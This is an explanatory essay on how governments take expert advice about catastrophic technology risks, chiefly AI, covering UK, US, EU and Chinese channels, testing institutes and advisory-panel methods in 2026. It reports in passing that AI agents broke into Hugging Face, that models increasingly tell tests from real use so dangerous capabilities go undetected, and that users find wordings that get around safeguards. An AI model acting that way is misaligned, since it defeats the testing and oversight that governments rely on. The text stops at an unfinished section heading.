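# How national governments consult outside experts on catastrophic technology risks, and how policymakers' understanding can be judged

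## What it means to consult experts on a catastrophic risk

Governments consult experts about dangers that their own officials lack the time, training or equipment to assess. They have sought advice on nuclear weapons, pandemics and genetic engineering, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most prominent case.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister on policy, and read from a letter dated the day before. The two directors of the government body that tests advanced AI systems had written the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed that "AI capabilities could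 advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" but were still "highly uncertain".

Burnham, the prime minister, could not check this himself, so he relied on the institute, which relied partly on the companies whose products were in question. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, the directors drew on three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. They cited Anthropic's figure that its Claude AI models did the main part of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The directors acknowledged that many of their statistics rested on developers' internal estimates.

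A scene like this raises the question of how the advice reached the official, including who picked the experts, who paid them, what they had access to, and who else was in the room. It also raises the question of whether the official understood the advice. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) recorded that Burnham also told the committee that the world was "at the tipping point", which is firmer than anything in the passage he read out. He may have understood the directors' doubt and judged that it was no reason to wait, or he may have absorbed the alarm but not the doubt, and his words fit either reading. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reported that his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Times Radio later that week that he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction. A person can be worried without being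 able to explain the core structure of the risk, meaning the few causal links that produce the harm, defeat ordinary safeguards and set the point after which action is useless.

### Risk, expert, channel

A catastrophic technology risk is the possibility that a technology causes death or disruption on a national or global scale through misuse, accident or loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments requested after a 2023 summit, instead uses the term "emerging risks" for those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. That category is based on where a risk comes from, so it includes AI-written scams as well as loss of control. A definition based on scale excludes the scams but includes an engineered pathogen or an accidental nuclear launch, whether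 or not AI is involved.

An outside expert is a specialist whose main job is outside the government receiving the advice, whether in a university, a company, an institute or a campaign group. The letter does not count as outside advice, because its writers work at an institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, are outside experts, and Burnham had spoken to both of them two days before the hearing. Outside experts are not necessarily independent. Amodei, for example, has a larger stake in AI policy than almost anyone in government.

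A channel is a route by which expert advice reaches officials, such as a committee, a hearing, a private briefing or a commissioned study. Information can pass through more than one channel in turn, as when company data reached Burnham through the institute.

### The officials who receive the advice

"Government" covers people in very different positions. Ministers have the most power and usually the least time. Burnham could announce a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, on the same day he read out the letter. But parties choose ministers mainly for political aptitude, and new ministers can take a long time to learn a brief, according to Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, which presents Narayan, a former technology investor, as an exception. Burnham had held office for four months. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites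 the Financial Times's judgement that AI had looked like a "largely peripheral" matter for him at the start. The Financial Times also called his learning curve "steep".

Legislators make law and can demand answers in public, but they seldom run anything. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, one member of a UK Parliament committee wrote to the government to ask how confident it was in developers' safety testing before release. The member could require a reply but could not order a test. Legislators also divide their attention among all the subjects that come to a vote, and many of them are new to the job. In 2024, 335 people entered the House of Commons for the first time, making up more than half its members.

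Their staff, and ministers' staff, have hardly any formal power, but they influence which papers and visitors reach the people they work for, and some have training that those people lack. Narayan's head of office had been a fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and, as the profile discloses, the main funder of Transformer. Such an aide is more likely to convey an argument to a minister intact, but also adds their own views.

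Career officials stay when governments change. The US Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories, has about 10,000 employees, and the president chooses only 138 of them, according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators, a comparison of governments by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Career staff like the rest hold much of a government's technical training. They can read a technical annex, question its method and call the laboratory back, but they then have to persuade someone who has far less technical background and the authority to decide.

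### Why these risks strain ordinary science advice

Science advice works best when new data arrive regularly, because they can reveal mistakes in earlier advice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, monitored the outbreak, and ministers in recent crises have met experts online as often as weekly. Governments often can't check advice about catastrophic technology risks in this way.

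A catastrophic risk may have no past cases to count. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for British legislators, experts have identified theoretical pathways to loss of control of AI, but it is uncertain how likely or how damaging the outcome would be. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war either. The long record of natural pandemics is only a partial guide to a designed pathogen. Some smaller failures have occurred. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". But judging whether a small failure foretells a large one requires a theory of how the large one would happen, which is in dispute.

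Engineers made aircraft and boilers safer by studying the ones that failed, but that method doesn't work when the first serious failure may leave no chance to learn from it. According to the directors' letter, which UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* relays from Politico, evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people, may appear only once the process has begun. Testing before release, the obvious substitute, has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could pass unnoticed. This creates what they call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

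Experts also disagree about more than details. *Future risks of frontier AI*, an earlier UK government paper, stated that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind current AI. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence public statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but LeCun did not sign it. An official can therefore find a highly decorated scientist for either view. Counting the experts on each side does not settle much, especially if the count comes from a list of signatures. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the singer Grimes also signed the statement.

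The hardest problem with AI is probably that companies hold the information. They use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so public bodies risk learning late what the systems can do. Even the UK institute needs permission to test models. In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get access to either company's new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributed this to the US government, which wanted to review the models first. Narayan lobbied against the restriction, and in October the White House gave way, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable',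 minister warns*. The institute regained access, but the dispute showed that a foreign government could block its testing.

Governments also hold relevant secrets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (the body has since been renamed) argued that only governments can run certain national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. A company may know its model thoroughly but not know which answers would help a weapons programme.

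The people who do know the models have money at stake. On the day of Burnham's hearing, Amodei published an essay asking US lawmakers for new powers over AI developers, two weeks after Anthropic's record stock market debut, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Some people see such warnings as marketing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning of his own, insisted that they were not a stunt. An official cannot tell from the words alone whether a warning is marketing, and rejecting everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who have worked with the newest systems.

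### Facts, forecasts, options and cover

According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called Amodei and Hassabis and asked what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. These are roughly requests for facts, a forecast and options. Governments sometimes also want political cover, though they seldom ask for it openly. The same answer can meet one of these needs well and another poorly.

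Someone who wants facts needs to know what was measured, who measured it, and whether anyone else could repeat the measurement. The 26% figure is a limited fact because it comes from Anthropic and describes supervised work. A minister who repeats it as "AI now does a quarter of the research" leaves out both qualifications, and the supervision matters a good deal to anyone worried about control.

A forecast should name an event, a date and a probability, so that people can check it later. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did this in September 2026 when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports that Hinton, asked that month how long Congress had to act, answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He gave a deadline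 but named no event, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

Officials can learn little about the accuracy of even a well-formed forecast of catastrophe by waiting to see what happens. Suppose an official thinks the ten-year risk of human extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The probability that humanity survives the decade is 0.90 on the first view and 0.99 on the second. If humanity does survive, the official's confidence in the 10% view should fall only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. To be useful, such a forecast therefore has to include its reasoning and earlier signs that would show whether that reasoning is going wrong.

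Experts can also give officials a set of policy options. A good set covers courses of action the expert dislikes, including doing nothing, and gives the cost and likely effect of each. Choosing between them involves values, and the choice belongs to the official. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no specific policy recommendations. In his essay, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, a government power to halt dangerous models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use their newest models to train the next ones. That package may be good, but it is the one an interested party favours, and an official who wanted a full set of options would still need to ask somebody else for the others.

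Cover means using an expert's authority to justify a decision or share the blame for it. British ministers often claimed to be "following the science" during the pandemic, but according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators, evidence to the later public inquiry showed that it was sometimes unclear which science they meant. The same assessment gives the UK nine points out of ten for harnessing scientific knowledge. Advice works best as cover when it is short, unanimous and quotable, and leaves out the expert's doubts. Publishing the full advice partly guards against this, because anyone can then compare it with what the minister claimed. Burnham had the directors' letter published on the afternoon he quoted it, which may well have strengthened his political case too.

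### A map of the channels

Two features separate the main channels: who starts the contact, and how much of it enters the public record.

| Channel | Who usually starts it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientific advisers and ministry advisory boards | Government | Regular reports; everyday advice mostly stays private |
| Commissions and commissioned studies | Government | Usually a final report |
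| Testing institutes and international scientific panels | Government | Published findings; some results stay private |
| Committee hearings and written questions | Legislators | A transcript, a broadcast or a letter |
| Private briefings for legislators | Legislators or experts | Whatever those present choose to repeat |
| Meetings and calls with company heads | Either side | Often just the fact that they took place |
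| Open letters, resignations and public warnings | Experts | All of it |

Outsiders can judge expert advice only if it was recorded. When committees of the Bundestag, the German parliament, hear experts on major bills, parliamentary television broadcasts the session. The US Senate's briefing on the dangers of AI in September 2026, by contrast, was private. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would hold the bipartisan briefing, and Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, explained that it was not a formal hearing, so it produced no minutes or sworn testimony. Hinton spoke to reporters afterwards, but there is little record of what the senators asked or whether they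 understood the answers.

Keeping a draft policy private can also limit who gets heard, because people who do not know what it contains cannot point out its mistakes. The White House drew up a framework for reviewing advanced AI models and did not publish it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies saw a preview, while developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, were largely left out.

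Everyone can read an uninvited public warning, and no official has to respond to it, though some do. In the week that Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate, Burnham faced questions on AI in the Commons. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" that week, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

Much advice fits none of the rows. In Australia, much of the contact between officials and academics is informal and happens through personal acquaintance. In Canada, Andrea Migone and colleagues surveyed academics in 2022 and found a small elite in constant contact with policymakers. Earlier studies had missed this group because they looked at average levels of contact. Two governments with identical formal committees may therefore hear from very different numbers of people.

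## Advisers, committees and studies that ministers commission

Formal advice usually begins with a request from government. Someone turns the request into a question that specialists can answer and chooses the specialists. They debate the evidence and send back advice short enough for a minister to read. Mistakes can happen at any step, and the minister often can't tell where. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which assembles outside scientists during a crisis, is an unusually well-documented example of this process. It met more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic and eventually published its minutes, and a public inquiry has since examined its work.

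### Framing the question

SAGE meets only in emergencies. COBR, the committee through which British ministers manage a crisis, activates it, although the government's chief scientific adviser can call a precautionary meeting first, as Patrick Vallance did in January 2020. The chief scientific adviser chairs the group, and the chief medical officer for England co-chaired it during the pandemic. A secretariat of civil servants drafts the agenda from questions it collects from departments.

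Expert advice of this kind suits narrow questions. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the British government needed to know whether radiation endangered its citizens in Tokyo. Its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) worked out a "reasonable worst case" for the damaged reactors and concluded that even then people in Tokyo would not have to leave on health grounds. The decision remained with the government, and the Foreign Office still told its citizens there to consider leaving, partly because the disaster had disrupted transport and supplies.

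The pandemic was much harder to reduce to a question. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, SAGE gave high-quality advice "at extreme pace", but the government's failure to state clear objectives made that advice less effective. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but to say whether schools should close, they need to know how many infections the government will accept and what else it wants to protect. SAGE also did not cover economics, so ministers heard about the benefits of a lockdown from one body and the economic harm from another. From mid-2020, a Cabinet Office taskforce gathered departments' questions and sent them to SAGE as formal commissions. This made the questions clearer, but ministers still had to choose the objectives.

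A chief scientific adviser is the person best placed to send a bad question back. Britain has had one for the whole government since 1964, and most departments now have their own, often an academic on loan for a few years. An adviser who knows the field can get a minister to replace a question that has no usable answer, such as "Is AI dangerous?", with one that does, such as "Could a model now on sale help a trained biologist past the step that usually stops them?" But one adviser has to cover every science, and will be a specialist in only one or two.

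In the United States, departments often ask the National Academies to study large questions. The Academies are private non-profit bodies that have advised the government since Congress chartered the first of them in 1863. The department and the Academies negotiate a written "statement of task" before work starts. The study committee must stay within it, but anyone can read the statement and see what it leaves out.

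The question an advisory body is given can also influence its advice. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, a panel of business leaders and former officials, to advise on the military's use of the technology. Its 2021 final report ran to more than 700 pages and, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, repeatedly stressed the danger of moving too slowly. That emphasis may have been right, but a panel given this task was more likely to focus on slow adoption than on whether anyone could control the systems.

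### Choosing the experts

SAGE's chair and secretariat invite the people they think an emergency requires. They can do this within hours, but busy officials tend to invite scientists they already know, who tend to know one another, so the panel can become like-minded without anyone intending it. The public could not judge the selection until May 2020, when the government first published the participants' names. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended open recruitment, along with representation for the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Open recruitment has to happen between emergencies, so in practice it means keeping a broad list of people to call.

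The United States has tried to solve the problem by law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that include outsiders and give collective advice to the president or an agency. Each group must have a charter and a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and its meetings and papers must generally be open to the public. In 2020, after the privacy group EPIC sued for access to the meetings and records of the National Security Commission on AI, a federal judge ruled that the commission had to comply with the act. Balance is much harder to enforce than openness, because the law sets no quota and leaves agencies to decide which points of view count.

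The act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. In 2005 a federal appeals court, ruling on Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, held that outsiders who take part without a vote or a veto do not count as members. This leaves a large gap, because a president can appoint only officials as members, invite chosen outsiders to take part without a vote or a veto, and keep the meetings closed.

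The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) shows how much freedom the law leaves presidents in choosing advisers. Presidents have had such councils since Franklin Roosevelt set up a Science Advisory Board in 1933, according to Deseret News (2026). In Donald Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on PCAST were university scientists. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found only one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, among the first 13 members of the new council in March 2026. Almost all the others were current or former chief executives, and seven of the 13 had led companies that sell AI, chips or computing, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Earlier councils also included people from industry, but they were mostly heads of research and chief technology officers, who are more likely to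 know how a system was built and tested. The White House said it would appoint more members, up to a limit of 24.

The US National Academies post the names of a proposed committee, take public comments on it and ask members to disclose conflicts of interest before the list becomes final. A full study usually takes a year or more. In 2020 the Academies tried a faster format, the "rapid expert consultation". They answered White House questions about the new coronavirus within days but had far less time to look for opposing views.

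Anyone may reply to a public request for comment, so officials don't choose whom they hear from. The White House received more than 10,000 responses when it asked in 2025 what should go into its AI action plan. But respondents are not a fair sample, because companies have staff to write submissions, while university researchers usually have to find the time. The number of comments can also be misleading. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake. Commenters also don't have to answer one another's objections, so officials with less technical knowledge than the commenters have to weigh the claims.

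### Weighing the evidence

SAGE left much of the technical argument to subgroups. In its modelling subgroup, university teams ran separate models of the epidemic, compared the results and agreed on a "consensus statement" for SAGE. The teams combined their estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, into a range. Combining estimates protects against one team's error, but not against an error that all the teams share. If all the models use the same faulty data, their results will agree and seem to confirm one another.

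People on face-to-face committees also defer to whoever is senior, confident or first to speak. The Delphi method is meant to remove that pressure. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed it at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In its first trial, in 1951, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Each expert answered alone, saw anonymised information about the others' reasoning, and revised their estimate over several rounds. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at first, and closer to twice the smallest by the end. But no one could check whether the estimates had become more accurate, and a Delphi panel can converge simply because people dislike being the outlier.

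One way to check experts is to measure their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average over many forecasts is better. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their results. Each expert first gives ranges for quantities that the organisers already know, and those whose ranges are reliable and narrow count for more in the real exercise. Scientists have used the method since the 1990s to advise on the volcano that threatens the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

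Suitable practice questions are hard to find for catastrophic technology risk. If an expert accurately predicts next year's AI test scores, that is some evidence of judgement, but it's a weak basis for trusting the same person's estimate of the probability of extinction.

### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

A policy Delphi questions experts in rounds, as a standard Delphi does, but to map their disagreement rather than reduce it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one, run in mid-2024, on how Europe should govern AI. The researchers invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so 29 people took part in total. The first-round respondents were eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups,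 five EU policymakers and two people from industry.

On many questions, the panel rated likelihood and desirability separately, which turned out to be the most useful part of the design. In the first round, 86% thought strong global institutions or treaties for AI by 2030 were desirable, but only 28% thought they were likely. Some 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. The panel also ranked six ways to keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changed. Money for enforcement came first, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision, came last.

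The study also shows how a summary can overstate agreement. Ojanen and colleagues reported "high" consensus when about 80% of answers fell on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale. By that rule the panel reached high consensus, at 82%, on whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models over safety concerns. But those answers were split evenly between "unlikely" and the neutral midpoint, so a minister who read only the word "high" would wrongly think that the panel had ruled the restrictions out.

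The wording of the question also mattered. It asked about risks to democratic societies and let respondents pick at most three. Only five of 22 chose the safety and security of advanced systems as a leading risk, while 12 chose the concentration of power in AI companies. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how respondents would rank threats to human life.

The exercise was a weak test of the Delphi method. The researchers gave the second-round panel general findings from the first round but not the full results, and they let new people join. Respondents therefore had little chance to revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons, which is the main purpose of having rounds. The choice was defensible because the researchers wanted a wide range of views more than a consensus. They acknowledged that the shortage of industry respondents may have made the panel more favourable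 to regulation.

### Writing up disagreement

SAGE's minutes record a collective view, with labels such as "high confidence" or "low confidence" on individual statements, and generally leave out who argued what. This lets scientists change their minds without embarrassment, but it also hides how opinion was divided. Suppose ten experts each put the chance of a disaster at 50%, while in another group five say 10% and five say 90%. Both groups average 50%, and a note of low confidence could describe either, but the members of the second group probably disagree about how the disaster would come about, and a minister should ask why.

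Whether dissent inside SAGE reached ministers therefore depended heavily on the two officials who chaired it and briefed the prime minister in person. Dissenters outside SAGE could reach ministers in other ways, such as the video meeting Boris Johnson held on 20 September 2020 with scientists who included critics of lockdowns. The next day SAGE listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider immediately. Johnson chose milder restrictions, and the public could not compare them with the advice until the minutes came out three weeks later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that an early circuit breaker might have shortened the second national lockdown or even avoided it. Hearing dissenters did not improve the decision in that case, though a prime minister can hardly weigh a minority view without hearing it.

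The United States has sometimes dealt with disagreement among advisers by counting votes. In 2004 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of biological experiment that needed review because they might help someone make a weapon, and the government set up an advisory board on such research. In 2012 the board had to decide whether two teams should publish work on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. It backed one revised paper unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6, and the split was public.

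Even so, one of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to government officials that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. Outsiders can see from a vote that members disagreed, but not whether they heard a fair selection of the evidence. The National Academies reduce this risk by sending a draft to outside reviewers, whom the committee must answer, and by keeping it from the sponsor until the review is over. Members who still disagree can add a dissenting statement, but few do, perhaps because committees work hard to find wording that everyone can sign. Such wording can be too general to help anyone decide.

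### What reaches the person who decides

Ministers seldom read the full evidence. They get a page or two, a slide, or a spoken briefing from a chief adviser, and the qualifications are usually dropped first. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, British planners published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and the country went on to record 457. Much of the press had treated the planning scenario as a forecast.

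Words for probability cause similar trouble. In 1951 American intelligence analysts told policymakers that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the office that produced the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. SAGE's confidence labels described how good the evidence was, not how probable an event was. A hurried reader may mistake high confidence that an event is unlikely for a high probability that it will happen.

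China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top body of about two dozen people, gets some of its expert advice at regular "collective study sessions", where a specialist lectures, members discuss the subject and the general secretary gives a speech. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. At the 2025 session, Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities. A 2021 session covered biosecurity.

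Few Western cabinets set aside time for lectures by academics, as China's leaders do. But party offices choose the topic and the lecturer and reportedly review the script beforehand, so lecturers have good reason to avoid surprises. State media publish Xi's conclusions but little of the lecture or discussion, so outsiders can't tell whether an academic changed anyone's mind or supplied the background to a policy the party had already settled.

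Chinese ministries also use expert committees that work more like Western ones. In 2019 the science ministry set up a committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. The committee published principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. Unlike the study-session lecturers, its members could shape a document published in their committee's name. As in the West, publishing principles does not show that leaders followed them.

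### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force through which the US government commissions advice on AI risk. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who used to run the US financial markets regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out that he is not an AI researcher. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

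In his announcement, Trump told the task force to deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement did not mention scientists or universities. A researcher could perhaps take part through a public interest group, but nobody was assigned to find researchers.

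The charter, as the press has described it, does little to fill the gap. The task force is to report within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its members are senior officials, including Vice President JD Vance. The two "external participants" are David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a political scientist and former secretary of state. None of the published accounts mentions a role for independent AI researchers. If Sacks and Rice have no vote, the task force would probably be exempt from the advisory committee law under the 2005 Cheney ruling. By contrast, a 2021 White House task force on AI research infrastructure had a dozen members from government, companies and universities,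 according to Nextgov's *White House Forms Team to Develop Blueprint for National AI Infrastructure* (2021).

The task force's framing also leans towards industry. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that it would leave industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. That settles in advance much of what an independent study would examine, namely whether companies can manage the risks by themselves. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that he might allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation, an approach most of the European panel had rejected in the policy Delphi.

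The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it also agreed to commission a PCAST report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last could cover loss of control, so the report's scope is broader than the charter's emphasis on industry might suggest.

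Independent scientists could therefore contribute through PCAST, but the March list had just one from a university. Sacks co-chairs PCAST, which will write the report, and also takes part in the body that asked for it. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's purpose as making recommendations on "strengthening American leadership in science and technology". PCAST can call on outside specialists, and naming them and publishing their comments in the report would address some of these doubts.

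The government's own account of the meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, gave a slightly different list of people to consult: AI developers, other industry groups, consumer and civil liberties advocates, and law enforcement agencies. It left out the religious organisations on the other list, and neither list included researchers. The members discussed no new laws or rules. They planned a system for AI companies to report security breaches and other incidents, and warned that they would not tolerate late notification, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

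At the next reported meeting, on 12 November, the emphasis moved from warnings to incentives. Members discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. The meeting was closed, and the details came from an anonymous official.

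PCAST's advisers will also know that they are writing for Trump, who had earlier called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Advisers who can guess how he will react may soften a finding without being told to. Some critics see a similar danger at the small US government centre that tests AI models. It has stopped publishing its research, and former officials say that the government asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

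Neither the task force nor PCAST appeared to have published its report by early December 2026. The 120 days, counted from the charter's adoption, end on 12 February 2027, and the charter reportedly allows the work to continue after that.

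## Testing institutes and scientific panels for AI

PCAST and similar committees weigh evidence that others produce. For advanced AI, most of that evidence has come from the companies selling it. In 2023 the British government began to produce some of its own by hiring researchers, several of them from AI companies, to test models directly at what is now the AI Security Institute. The United States set up a similar body the same year, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

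Before AI, governments employed scientists to study other dangerous technologies. America's nuclear weapons designers, for example, work in government-owned laboratories. Companies own the AI systems, so government scientists have to ask them for access.

A test result is easier to check than a committee member's opinion, which a minister can compare only with other opinions. Other scientists can question the test's method and, if they have access to the same model, repeat the test.

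### How the institutes test a model

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. A company usually gives the testers remote access shortly before release and keeps the model on its own computers, so it has a say in which version they see and for how long. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older ones, so all five major American developers were taking part, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

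Developers often supply models for testing with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to CAISI. Safeguards block requests for help building a weapon, so tests with them in place would reveal little about the model's underlying capabilities. Officials also need to know what a model can do without safeguards, because a thief could strip them from a stolen model, and users keep finding wordings that get around them.

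The institutes mainly test whether a model can break into computer systems and whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The UK institute also studies whether a model could evade human control. To test hacking, staff give the model a simulated network to attack. In biology, they compare its answers with those of specialists, and in some studies they observe how far novices get in a laboratory with and without its help.

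In April 2026 the UK institute published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. If the attempts are independent, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A success shows that a model can do something, at least against a simulated network with nobody defending it. A run of failures does not show that it can't, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about once in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and more skilful testers might have got better results from it.

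The institute sits inside a government department, so its staff can quickly brief British ministers and security agencies on results without publishing anything, and its directors could write to Burnham directly. Staff also share findings with the developer, which may then fix a weakness before release.

CAISI is further from the top of government, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Evaluators from other agencies can join its tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can draw on secret weapons knowledge. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but only a handful are public. It has also stopped publishing its research.

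CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, which leaves it exposed to political pressure. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country to run it and held the job for four days. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the job, a standard remedy for a conflict of interest, but this did not satisfy the White House.

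### The American pre-release review

The day before CAISI announced the May agreements, the press reported that the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models, partly because of Mythos. The framework the White House finalised in August was voluntary. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release. The framework's tests cover the models' hacking capabilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

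Little else about the terms is known. In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models would count as "frontier", and whether companies could really refuse. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the final text had settled any of these questions, or whether it let officials delay a release.

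In September, the White House's wish to go first was reportedly enough to delay the UK institute's access to new models, which suggests that companies would find it hard to refuse the White House. Another concern is that, if the framework covers only hacking, it leaves out loss of control as well as biological weapons, which CAISI assesses under its own agreements.

### The EU's scientific panel

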